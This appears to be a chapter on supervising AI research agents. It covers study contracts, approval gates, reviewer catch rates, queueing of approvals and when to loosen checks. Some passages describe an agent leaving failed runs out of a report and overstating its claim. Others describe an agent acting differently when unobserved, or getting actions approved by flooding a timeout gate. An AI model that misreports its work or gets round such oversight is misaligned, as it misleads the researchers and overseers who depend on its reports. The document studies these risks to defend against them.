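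None of these studies measured how well models check research results, and some of the models are now old. The correlations could be higher or lower for current models on scientific work. But there is little reason to assume they are zero, so a laboratory that combines two AI reviewers should not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss an error. A fixed program that counts result files probably has less in common with an AI reviewer than a second AI reviewer would, though these studies didn't test that pairing.

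Gorbett and colleagues detect shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking each checker about a claim and its opposite. If two checkers each accept both "B had the higher average" and "A had the higher average", they certainly share an error. The method can't detect cases where both checkers consistently prefer the wrong answer.

A laboratory can find out more by planting errors. It could take 100 correct analyses, drop failed runs from some, use the wrong dataset in others, and record which errors each checker misses. If two checkers each miss ten of the 100 errors independently, they should have about one miss in common. Five or six in common would indicate a correlation of about 0.5.

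## From result to published claim: approved study plans and claim limits

Suppose one of method A's training runs fails as well as three of method B's, so 20 of the 24 planned runs succeed. Independent checkers recompute the accuracy of all 20 saved models and find no mistakes. The agent then writes up the comparison:

1. It averages the results it has, 80% for A over 11 runs and 82% for B over nine.
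2. It puts the averages in a table and leaves out the number of runs.
3. It writes in the summary that B had the higher accuracy on this benchmark.
4. It concludes that B is better for models of this kind.

The agent needed only permission to read results and write a draft, so the gate had nothing to block. But the draft leaves out the four failures and presents a result on one dataset as a general claim. Other groups may switch to B because of it.

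None of this requires deception. A program that retries failed jobs and saves only the successes will drop the failures by default.

### What a study contract fixes

In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Eitan Waks and Ben Glocker of Imperial College London propose a remedy in which a person approves a study contract before the first run. The contract is a fixed description of the study that includes its planned runs, required evidence and permitted claims. They write it as C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π). The last column below shows how the parts might look for the weekend study.

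| Part | What it fixes | Comparison of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The question and the limit on the claim | Which method is more accurate on this benchmark? |
| D | The data | One version of the dataset, with a fixed test set |
| A | The arms, or options to compare | Methods A and B |
| M | Measurements and decision rules | Average test accuracy; a failed run counts as 10% |
| R | The expected runs | 12 seeds for each method |
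| O | The evidence each claim needs | An outcome for all 24 runs and a saved model for each finished one |
| H | Who has approved what | The researcher approved version 1 on Friday |
| Π | Permitted changes along the way | Repeat a run once, with the same seed, if a machine breaks down |

The agent can read the contract, work under it and propose a new version, but it can't approve its own proposal. The approval covers a hash of the contract and the version of the software that turns it into jobs, so a later change to either cancels the approval.

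A matching hash doesn't show that the software translated the plan faithfully. The settings that matter also aren't always obvious. For example, changing the batch size, the number of examples a model processes at once, can change how the model learns, even though it looks like an engineering detail. The contract therefore has to state whether the agent may adjust the batch size.

The list of expected runs keeps failures from being left out of the record. The final record must account for all 24 runs, even if some are excluded from the averages. A run that the agent repeats still counts as one expected run, with two attempts. The contract has to specify how to treat failures before anyone sees the results. Under the rule in the table, A wins with an average of 74.2% to B's 64%. If the contract instead excluded runs that failed because of a machine fault, and all four failures had that cause,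 B would keep its lead of 82% to 80%. Either rule could be reasonable, but an agent that chooses between them after seeing the averages can choose the winner.

The limits on claims are "typed", meaning each claim has separate fields, such as population, task, dataset, comparison, measurement and site. A program can compare these fields with those in the contract. The conclusion about "models of this kind" would fail because the contract covers only one benchmark. Missing evidence can also narrow a claim without blocking it. For example, if nobody has tested a method at a second site, the contract can permit a claim about the benchmark and block one about several sites.

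In one trial, Waks and Glocker's software blocked a claim that failed on seven such fields and returned the broadest claim the contract allowed, although the audit as a whole did not pass. A person or agent still has to translate the written claim into fields. If the agent labels "B is better" as a claim about one benchmark, the software may approve the label even though readers see a broader claim.

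A person must prove their identity outside the agent's conversation to approve the contract, waive a requirement, authorise the use of data or promote the report beyond a draft. A reply of "looks good" in the chat doesn't count. When Waks and Glocker tried 14 unauthorised actions of this kind, the software refused 11. The test never reached the other three, so it doesn't show whether the software would have refused them.

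### Identical results under different plans

Suppose a reviewer receives a folder with results for A and B on one dataset. The claim is eligible if the contract made a test on a second dataset optional, but not if the contract required it.

A reviewer who sees only the folder can't tell these cases apart, so a fixed rule gives the same answer to both. Answering at random doesn't help. A reviewer who accepts the folder with probability *q* wrongly accepts the ineligible claim with probability *q* and wrongly rejects the eligible one with probability 1 − *q*. The two error rates add up to 100%, however capable the reviewer is. The reviewer can avoid this only by declining to answer or by seeing the contract.

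The argument applies only when the folder lacks the deciding fact. A careful reader could notice that a general conclusion is based on one benchmark, and might wonder why A has 11 results and B has nine. But if the agent had kept nine of each, nothing in the folder would show that the plan had 24.

### A test with 18 model judges

Waks and Glocker made eight pairs of study packages, each consisting of a sound version and a version with a planted fault. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages one at a time, without the approved contracts. Each model could call a package flawed or sound, or abstain if it lacked the information to decide.

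| Planted fault | Judges that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Hashes show that the plan changed after approval | 18 |
| The methods had unequal seeds, training or stopping rules | 17 |
| A general claim rests on internal evidence | 17 |
| The list of files for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The jobs that ran differ from the approved ones | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
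| Nothing states how the data were split | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The judges flagged 104 of the 144 altered cases. For the first six faults, where something in the package looks wrong, they flagged 101 of 108. For the last two, where something is absent, they flagged 3 of 36.

This fits the argument about identical folders, but the instructions may also explain part of the gap. They included the statement that "absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect", which would discourage the judges from flagging a missing file.

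No judge called an altered study sound. The other 40 cases were 32 abstentions and eight technical failures, so the test doesn't show that the judges would have let flawed studies through. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 sound cases, so a laboratory that sent every abstention to a person would have to review many sound studies.

A rule-based checker blocked all eight altered studies and none of the sound ones. Its comparison with the judges is unequal, as Waks and Glocker acknowledge. The checker had the approved contract and applied the rule for the fault in question, while the judges had neither the contract nor a hint about which fault to look for. Waks and Glocker also wrote the studies and the faults themselves. A model with the same information might have done as well as the checker. They propose that experiment but haven't run it. Whatever its result, a laboratory has good reason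 to give the approved plan to any reviewer it uses.

### Leaving room for discovery

A fixed plan could hinder research. If B's failures all come from one bad setting, the obvious next step is to change the setting. Waks and Glocker would therefore let the plan change under fixed rules. The contract can state which decisions may depend on early results, which settings the agent may search, and when it may stop or add runs. To go beyond these limits, the agent must request an amendment or start an exploratory branch, whose claims have a lower status.

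In the weekend study, the agent could investigate B's failures immediately in an exploratory branch. If it found that smaller training steps prevented them, it could propose a new 24-run comparison with that change, but it could not add the repaired runs to the original average.

A rule written in advance can still be unfair. "Add runs until B is ahead" is clear but favours B. The person approving the contract has to consider how each permitted change could affect the result.

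Waks and Glocker have built only part of this design. Their software can control retries under approved rules, but it does not yet have general support for changes such as early stopping. They also warn that an agent rewarded for producing permitted claims could propose narrow studies with trivial conclusions.

### Registered reports in human science

Human researchers already use a similar arrangement called a registered report. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the plan passes review, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can later make only minor changes, with an editor's approval, but they may add exploratory analyses. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and reports that over 300 journals now offer it.

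After the study, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and reported any departures from it. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* argues that this review makes departures easier to spot than registering a plan alone does, because the reviewers assess both the plan and the final paper.

Registered reports contain far more negative results than ordinary papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, against 4% in 152 ordinary papers from the same journals. Researchers' predictions are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so many negative results probably never reach the ordinary papers. But researchers may also choose the format for ideas they doubt, which would explain some of the gap.

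*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and the two groups as equally novel and creative. This is some evidence that the format doesn't make research less original, although ratings of finished papers can't reveal discoveries that someone missed by sticking to a plan.

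*How can we make sound replication decisions?* notes that deviations from study plans are very common, even when a detailed analysis plan exists. Journals differ in how they handle these deviations, according to *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution*, and some may let authors amend the plan.

A study contract could automatically catch some departures from the plan, such as a missing run. But outside experts review a registered report's plan, while the researcher running the study might be the only person who approves a contract. Unlike a registered report, a contract also doesn't guarantee publication, so the researcher still has a reason to hope for a striking result and overlook problems with it.

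### Approval for one exact version

An approved claim can change before it reaches readers. Suppose the researcher approves the sentence "B's average was higher in the runs that finished", and the agent later shortens it to "B's average was higher". The approval and the result files are genuine, but the researcher approved only the original sentence.

Tiltack and colleagues address this with Publication Authority, their term for permission to publish one exact version, once, with a stated status. A meaningful edit ends the permission. This permission closely resembles the single-use permit for a training job, except that it covers everything the reader will see. Their protocol issues a permit only if six checks pass.

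| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Does the claim have all the support that the policy requires? |
| Runs and files | Do the required runs exist, and do they belong to this version? |
| Measurement | Does the record state what was and wasn't measured? |
| Authorisation | Did an entitled person approve this exact version? |
| Presentation | Does the published page include the approved limitations? |
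| History | Does the record include later challenges, corrections and withdrawals? |

The protocol fails closed. It doesn't combine the results into a score, so strong evidence can't make up for a missing approval. An empty field doesn't count as a pass. If the policy covers testing on a second dataset and nobody tested B on one, that result must be recorded as "not measured". After publication, corrections go into the record as new entries, and the old version remains.

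Tiltack and colleagues tested the rules in ten small computer models of the protocol. The models reached 110,764 distinct states without breaking a safety rule, and 76 deliberately unsafe versions all failed or exposed a blind spot as expected. These tests support the logic of the rules but don't show how many mistakes the rules would prevent at a real journal. Nobody has tried the protocol in the field or built an independent version from the specification alone. Tiltack and colleagues also acknowledge that the presentation check reads only registered parts of a page. A limitation in a hidden registered part could therefore pass the check without any reader seeing it.

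### A checker that accepted 291 of 302 unsupported answers

Linking an approval to an exact version also preserves any mistake in the approval. Tiltack and colleagues cite an example from *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), which tested the checker that decides whether an AI-written answer can be published in a system called Lightcap. The checker was given 900 answers that people had already compared with the source material. People had marked at least one passage as unsupported in 302 of them.

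The checker uses a model to assess several things at once, including whether the answer fits the request and whether the evidence supports it. For comparison, Alpay and Alpay gave the same model the simpler task of deciding whether the evidence supported every factual statement.

| Policy | Unsupported answers accepted | Supported answers accepted | Unsupported share of published answers |
|---|---|---|---|
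| Publish everything | 100% | 100% | 33.6% |
| Lightcap's checker | 96.4% (291 of 302) | 95.2% | 33.8% |
| Simpler check | 13.6% (41 of 302) | 66.9% | 9.3% |

Lightcap's checker accepted unsupported answers slightly more often than supported ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was supported. The simpler check was much better at distinguishing the two but rejected a third of the good answers. The model had only 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better at either task. Still, the experiment shows that a checker's performance can depend heavily on the question it receives.

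Alpay and Alpay also tested whether approvals lapsed when they should. Lightcap blocked publication if the answer, the request or the requirements had changed since approval. But when only the evidence had changed, it accepted all 65 approved answers in the test. The approval didn't record which version of the evidence it relied on, so the system couldn't distinguish a current approval from an outdated one. Once Alpay and Alpay added the evidence version to the check, Lightcap rejected all 65.

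Checking every new version isn't enough if the checker is weak. In another test, a model revised answers to factual questions, and the checker reviewed each revision. The checker had approved 65 answers at the start. Among these, the first round of approved revisions corrected only three answers and changed nine that had matched the reference so that they no longer did. Some of those nine were still right but longer than the reference, and the overall change could be due to chance. But the checker later approved a revision that was clearly wrong, which replaced the sculptor Bernini with Canova.

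### Brain Researcher: a verdict for each claim

Brain Researcher, the brain-imaging platform whose automated review missed a scoring error, is a working system that gives each claim one of six verdicts: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. For a study planned in the system, a hashed "commitment card" records the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success before the analysis starts. Afterwards, a "claim card" records the conclusion, its scope, and the checks it passed and failed.

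Chen and colleagues tried the system on three studies with collaborating scientists. The table gives one claim or result from each.

| Subject | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and connections between brain networks | Supported in 12 of 24 comparisons | Qualified |
| Cocaine use, brain connections and behaviour | None of five planned associations held, and a search of 70 combinations found no others | Blocked as a confirmed finding |
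| Culture and social thinking | Six to eight entries per group, when at least 17 are recommended | Blocked as exploratory |

The first verdict is the most informative. All 12 favourable comparisons used one of two standard correlation measures, and all 12 unfavourable ones used one of two other measures of connection. An agent that reported only a standard correlation would have found consistent support for the hypothesis. Reporting only that half the comparisons were favourable would have hidden the pattern. The scientists had written this hypothesis in their own protocol instead of on a commitment card, so in this case the system reviewed a finished analysis rather than enforcing a plan.

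Brain Researcher also shows how an agent can explore before it commits to a test. In one project, it tried 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from brain scans, and the best reached a correlation of 0.487. The researcher then committed to a related method and compared it with a reconstruction of a published one. Over ten repeated tests, the chosen method had a median correlation of 0.332, against 0.235 for the reconstruction. The improvement looks real for this group of people, but 0.487 would have been a poor estimate of how well the method works. Choosing the best of many attempts tends to exaggerate performance, although 0.487 and 0.332 come from slightly different methods. The tests also used the same people as the search, so the result still needs confirmation on others.

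A second project came closer to that. The agent searched for patterns in how an AI model of the brain represents sounds, the researcher fixed a prediction, and the agent tested it on three new sets of recordings. The prediction held in all three. A further test on four unused collections was inconclusive, although three of them showed the same pattern.

The platform's main benchmarks measure steps that come before the verdict. Across seven models and 60 tasks, the first choice of analysis tool was correct 23.3% of the time without Brain Researcher and 93.6% with it. Some of this gain may come from how the correct answers were chosen, because a co-author helped select them and they may use the same vocabulary as the system. On another 50 questions, the share of claims with evidence that judges could find and confirm rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. Even with the system, nearly four in five claims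 lacked such evidence, usually because the cited source was real but was off topic or supported only part of the claim.

Chen and colleagues tested the system's verdicts on 60 prepared cases. It accepted none of the 16 invalid claims and blocked none of the five valid ones; the other 39 called for a warning. With only 16 invalid claims, the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as 19%, and five valid claims are too few to estimate the rate of wrong refusals reliably. The team assembled the cases after adding a check for a previously missed scoring error. They describe the test as a measure of consistency on standard examples, not of how many flawed claims would get through in real use.

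The researcher still writes the paper, so the paper can state a claim without its conditions even when the recorded verdict is "qualified", unless the publisher also checks the verdict.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

Publishers also have gates. arXiv is the largest server for preprints, which are papers that researchers share before or without peer review. On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that last month's papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

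arXiv relies on volunteer moderators, who had previously limited unusually prolific authors at their own discretion. As Gault (2026) reports, arXiv was receiving more papers of narrow scope, more sets of papers split from one study and more dense, AI-written text. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors were taking up much of the moderators' time and delaying good papers by days or weeks. arXiv had already tried other restrictions. It stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not been through peer review, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-generated work.

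The cap is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge a paper's quality, but for the same reason it can't separate sound claims from unsound ones. The report that left out four failed runs would be within the limit, while a careful researcher's third paper of the month would have to wait. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record, and that rejected papers count towards the limit. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that members of a large collaboration can get around the cap by taking turns to submit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper.

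Submissions rose again in October, the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. Growth did not visibly slow under the cap, but one month of data can't show how many papers would have arrived without it. The total also doesn't show whether the most prolific submitters, the cap's targets, submitted fewer papers.

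## Which actions to gate: costs, thresholds and widening an agent's authority

If the researcher had to approve every action in the 24-run study, the agent would spend much of the weekend waiting, and the researcher would soon stop reading the requests. Some actions have to go ahead unchecked. Five properties of an action help to decide which:

- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo it, and how quickly.
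- **Cost:** how much machine time, money or material it uses.
- **Effect on other people:** whose files, jobs or time it touches.
- **Reach:** whether its effects leave the project, as an email does.
- **Effect on belief:** whether it changes what people will conclude.

An action's effect on belief is easy to overlook. An edit to the scoring script takes seconds to undo, costs nothing and stays inside the project folder, but it can change all 24 results.

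An action can also seem reversible when only some of its effects are. Restoring files from a Caper snapshot, for example, doesn't recall a sent message. Shi and DiFranzo would put checks before steps that are hard to reverse, uncertain or likely to affect people other than the user. Only six of the 63 papers and documents they examined made clear where the checks were placed, and only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake.

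### Defaults for the 24-run study

The table assumes that the researcher approved the study plan on Friday.

| Action | Main consideration | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read papers, project data and logs | Changes nothing | Free |
| Write notes and plotting code in the project folder | Easy to undo | Free |
| Submit one of the 24 planned runs | Known cost | Free within a budget of 24 jobs |
| Repeat a run after a machine fault, with the same seed | Known cost, same rule for A and B | Free within a budget of one repeat per run |
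| Try new settings for B in an exploratory branch | Cost | Free within a separate budget |
| Delete temporary files that the agent created | Hard to undo, but a program can confirm who made them | Automated check |
| Mark a run as finished | Later steps rely on it | Automated check |
| Send the researcher a draft comparison | Affects belief | Automated check that it accounts for all 24 runs |
| Delete any other file | Hard to undo, may belong to someone else | Human approval, from the file's owner |
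| Edit the scoring script | Can change every result | Human approval |
| Change the plan or exclude a run | Can change the winner | Human approval |
| Message another person or post online | Leaves the project | Human approval |
| Publish a claim | Other groups may act on it | Human approval |
| Edit receipts, the gate's rules or the agent's own permissions | Disables the other checks | Never |
| Use an administrator's command to jump the queue | Takes machine time from other groups | Never |

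"Free" still has limits. Reading is free inside the project, but a colleague's unpublished results are outside it.

A budget suits actions that are harmless one at a time but use a lot of resources in bulk. It can limit time as well as the number of jobs. PegasusAI Studio, the gateway for scientific computing, flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. Its developers added this after a step that normally takes seconds occupied a machine for 40 minutes without showing an error.

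"Never" means the agent has no credentials for the action, so nobody can approve it with a careless click. Yang and colleagues recommend stricter controls for changes that affect more of the system. For example, a new permission rule would need stricter controls than a temporary script for one analysis, because the rule affects everything the agent does afterwards. They would also keep audit records and permission boundaries out of reach of any process by which an agent modifies itself.

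Companies that want their agents to work fast have kept some of the same gates. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code's automated reviewer. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block outright any command that deletes a folder and everything in it. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each call by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they show which actions some satisfied customers gate but not how well the gates work.

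### Permission for an action in its setting

Yang and colleagues attach permission to the action and its environment, and reject a single autonomy score. Giving each agent one trust level for everything it does would be simpler, but an agent's record on one action can be poor evidence about another. Submitting 500 jobs correctly shows that an agent can fill in a job request, but it is hardly evidence that the agent can tell whose models are in a shared folder.

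The same command can have different consequences in different settings. Deleting a folder called "old_models" may be harmless on a laptop with a backup but disastrous on a shared cluster. Yang and colleagues add that an agent's competence in one laboratory, or with one instrument configuration, doesn't automatically justify giving it authority in another. They would also narrow a permission again if the agent's pattern of failures changed.

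Some frameworks set autonomy by stage of research. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM Agents for Trustworthy AutoResearch in Wireless Communications*, divide a project into five stages, from reading the literature to writing the paper. At each stage, people can do the work with an agent's help, approve what the agent produces, or let the agent continue under a contract. The framework was demonstrated on a project to design a way to track a drone by radio, in which experts examined the work at every stage and approved the final claims. The demonstration didn't compare levels of autonomy, so it can't show which stages need a person.

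Permissions for a whole stage are also too broad. Submitting run 17 and rewriting the scoring script both belong to the simulation stage, but an error in the script would do far more damage.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation can help to choose between defaults. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong actions that the gate catches
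- *L*, the loss if a wrong action runs
- *c*, the cost of checking one action
- *f*, the share of sound actions that the gate blocks
- *B*, the cost of blocking a sound action

Without a gate, the average loss per action is *p·L*. With a gate, every action costs *c* to check, wrong actions that get through cost *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average, and blocked sound actions cost (1 − *p*)*f·B*. The gate pays if these three add up to less than *p·L*, which simplifies to

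*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·B*

The left side is the loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the cost of having it.

Suppose 1% of proposed deletions are wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000 in lost work. A gate that catches 89% of the wrong deletions, as Claude Code's classifier did in Anthropic's experiment, saves an average of $44.50 per proposed deletion. A gate that catches 13.6%, as the human testers did, saves $6.80. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2, so even the weaker gate is worth having unless it blocks many correct deletions.

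Human review of training jobs can cost more than it saves. If a mistaken job wastes $50 of machine time and 1% of jobs are mistaken, a perfect reviewer would save an average of 50 cents per job but cost $2. A program that compares the job with the plan costs almost nothing, so the automated check is worth running.

Reviewing the whole plan can still be worthwhile, because one mistake in it could waste all 24 jobs, or $1,200. Suppose one plan in ten contains such a mistake. A half-hour review costs $30, so it saves money on average if it catches more than a quarter of the faulty plans. This calculation leaves out the harm from a wrong conclusion, which is harder to price.

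Automated checks have drawbacks too. EviBound's two gates made its eight tasks take 8.3% longer, and Jing's sandbox refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. A refusal causes a longer delay when nobody is available to fix it. The researcher may fix one in 20 minutes during the afternoon, but one at two in the morning may leave the machines idle for hours.

### Why catch rates don't carry over

Published tests are one possible source of values for *d* and *f*. The next table applies four published results to the deletion example, with *p* at 1%, *L* at $5,000 and *B* at $20. In the experiment on approval displays, by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers saw an action's overall effect. The ambiguous tasks come from the test by Ji and colleagues, and the table includes only the actions that the classifier reviewed.

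| Reviewer and setting | Wrong actions caught | Sound actions blocked | Loss prevented per action | Cost of wrong blocks per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, dangerous coding commands | 13.6% | not reported | $6.80 | unknown |
| People, display arranged by effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | $37.90 | $2.81 |
| Classifier, dangerous coding commands | 89% | not reported | $44.50 | unknown |
| Classifier, ambiguous coding tasks | 29.7% | 31.9% | $14.85 | $6.32 |

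The first and third rows alone would support replacing people with the classifier, but the other two support keeping the people. The tests differ in how obvious the wrong actions were, how much the reviewer could see and how often something was wrong.

These differences can determine whether a gate saves more than it costs. If one deletion in 1,000 is wrong, the classifier in the last row prevents $1.49 of loss per action but causes $6.37 of unnecessary delay. With its 89% catch rate and the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported from its own staff's work, it would prevent $4.45 of loss and cause $0.08 of delay.

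A laboratory can estimate its own rates by planting bad requests among real ones, just as it can plant errors to test independent checkers. The executor must refuse the planted requests even if the reviewer approves them.

### Losses the rule can't handle

The calculation uses averages, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong deletions cost $50 each and the hundredth destroys data worth $500,000. The average loss is about $5,050. A gate that catches the 99 cheap mistakes and misses the expensive one has a 99% catch rate, but it prevents only $49.50 of that average loss. For actions like this, *d* should be the share of the total loss that the gate prevents, and nobody can estimate that share well from a handful of disasters.

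The rule also compares only acting with a gate and acting without one, and omits the option of not acting. As *L* grows, almost any gate becomes worthwhile, but so does not acting. Suppose an action is worth $100 to the study and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 million of damage. Without a gate, the expected loss is $10,000. A gate that catches 89% of such errors cuts this to $1,100. The gate saves many times what it costs, but the remaining expected loss is still 11 times what the action is worth.

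If the possible loss is unlimited, the expected loss after gating is also unlimited, however good the gate is. Expected loss is a poor guide even to some limited losses. A laboratory can absorb a wasted job every month but not a rare explosion, even if both have the same expected loss. Automation may also save one person time while putting someone else at risk of injury.

For such actions, it is better to reduce what can go wrong before considering who should approve them. The ion-trap group at Duke, for example, gave its agent no connection to the oven. On a cluster, the equivalent is giving the agent an account that can't write to anyone else's folder.

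### When agents propose faster than people review

So far, *c* has been the reviewer's time for one action. But when many agents share a reviewer, each request also waits for the ones ahead of it.

Suppose four agents each propose ten actions an hour and one person takes two minutes to review each action. The person can review 30 an hour but receives 40, so the backlog grows by ten an hour and reaches 80 after an eight-hour day. Clearing it would take another two hours and 40 minutes. If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue never exceeds four, but together the agents work at no more than three-quarters of their speed.

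Delays become serious even before requests exceed the reviewer's capacity. If requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of two minutes (the standard exponential model), the average time from request to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive per hour.

| Requests per hour | Share of reviewer's time | Average time to a decision |
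|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 min |
| 20 | 67% | 6 min |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min |
| 29 | 97% | 60 min |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

A reviewer can keep up with 40 requests an hour only by spending 90 seconds on each instead of two minutes, which probably lowers the catch rate.

Something like this happened at a software company studied from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had, on average, about twice as many to review.

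| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, so people commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before, even though the share they commented on fell. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. This looks like a limit on attention, though a reviewer can check a change carefully and approve it without comment, and automated reviewers may have left less for people to point out.

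Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, and He and colleagues warn that the measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The data come from one company that was enthusiastic about AI, so other organisations may adapt differently.

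Scientific publishing has the same imbalance. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that one author can now generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of effort, but AI can now produce it easily, so Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore the writing. A reviewer with too many requests has to decide what to stop reading, whether or not Kostakos's proposal is right for journals.

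He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer look at. For research agents, that means sending people fewer, more important requests. Before Claude Code's automated reviewer was available, an engineer at Nuro built a filter in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, a reviewer overloaded with 40 requests an hour would get only 4. The filter's mistakes would then matter more, because nobody would see the other 36.

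A laboratory can also limit how many requests an agent may have waiting for approval. An agent that reaches the limit should stop or work on something that needs no approval. If the gate instead approved requests after a timeout, an agent could get any action approved by submitting enough requests.

### When to remove a gate

An approval step that has never caught anything may be unnecessary, or it may not have run for long enough. Suppose people have supervised *n* comparable actions and found none wrong. The calculation used for EviBound's eight tasks then gives the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

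(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 actions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even if all 24 jobs in the weekend study ran perfectly, the rate could still be about 12%.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the loss. Ignoring wrongly blocked actions, even a perfect check stops being worth its cost when *p·L* falls below *c*. Putting 3/*n* in place of *p* gives the number of clean actions needed before removing the gate:

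*n* > 3*L*/*c*

If a check costs $2, a $50 training job needs 75 clean approvals before its gate can be removed, and a $5,000 deletion needs 7,500. Few research groups will ever supervise 7,500 deletions, so in practice the deletion gate stays. Lowering the cost of a check, *c*, makes the gate worth keeping for longer.

The calculation depends on several assumptions that research can easily break.

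The 3/*n* bound assumes that the reviewer noticed every failure. If people detect only a share *s* of failures, the bound becomes 3/(*n·s*). At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, 300 actions with no detected failures are compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Fewer but more thorough checks, in which someone recomputes the result or asks the file's owner, can therefore be better evidence than hundreds of quick approvals.

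The 24 jobs are not fully independent, because they use the same script and differ mainly in method and seed. If the script reads the wrong dataset, all 24 are wrong, so they count as only one test for that kind of error.

Relying on a count of past failures assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. A new model version, a different cluster or a less careful user can change the failure rate. After such a change, the old count is weak evidence and the laboratory should start a new one.

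**The laboratory chose *n* in advance.** If it instead restarts the count after every failure and waits for 300 clean actions in a row, even a poor agent will eventually succeed. Keeping the failures in the count is better. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so reaching 1% takes about 470 actions instead of 300.

Supervision may have changed the agent's behaviour. Reviewers correct an agent as they check its work, and those corrections stop once the gate is removed. The agent might also act differently when nobody is checking.

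Loosening a gate gradually is therefore safer. After 75 clean job submissions, the researcher could replace approval with an automated check and still inspect one job in 20 at random. These inspections would catch a large rise in failures but could easily miss a small one. If the agent submits 300 jobs a month, the researcher inspects 15, and if the failure rate has risen to 5%, the chance of seeing a failure in the first month is only about 54%. After a failure, the researcher should restore the approval step until someone understands the cause.

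### PegasusAI Studio's approval policy

PegasusAI Studio has faced this decision with real users and has so far kept its main gate. Thareja and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only answers questions and proposes changes. At "approve", the default, it acts but must ask before certain actions. At "autopilot", it acts without asking.

By default, reading and edits inside the user's workflow and data folders need no confirmation. Writing anywhere else in the user's home folder always does, because it could change the settings that control the agent's permissions. Submitting a workflow also always needs confirmation, even if the user has switched off prompts for routine commands.

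The policy is looser than the table for the 24-run study in one respect, because it lets the agent freely edit the project's analysis code. The software checks edited workflow generators for syntax errors and a readable interface, but these checks don't test whether the science is right. The user's approval of the submission therefore protects the results only if the user inspects the edits first.

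Confirming each submission is less work than it sounds, because a single submission can cover a workflow of hundreds of jobs. The confirmation is closer to approving all 24 runs together on Friday than to approving run 17 on its own.

One case shows what a looser rule might save. An agent was rebuilding the analysis behind the Event Horizon Telescope's image of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Two runs failed because three of the four software packages they needed hadn't been built properly. The agent found the cause, rebuilt and tested the packages with the user's approval, and submitted the workflow again. All 55 jobs succeeded less than an hour after the first failure, and the user had written only two chat messages.

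Thareja and colleagues mention resubmission after a repair as a candidate for autopilot, but they want evidence that agents do it reliably without correction. One success is almost no evidence, because by the same calculation as before, it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

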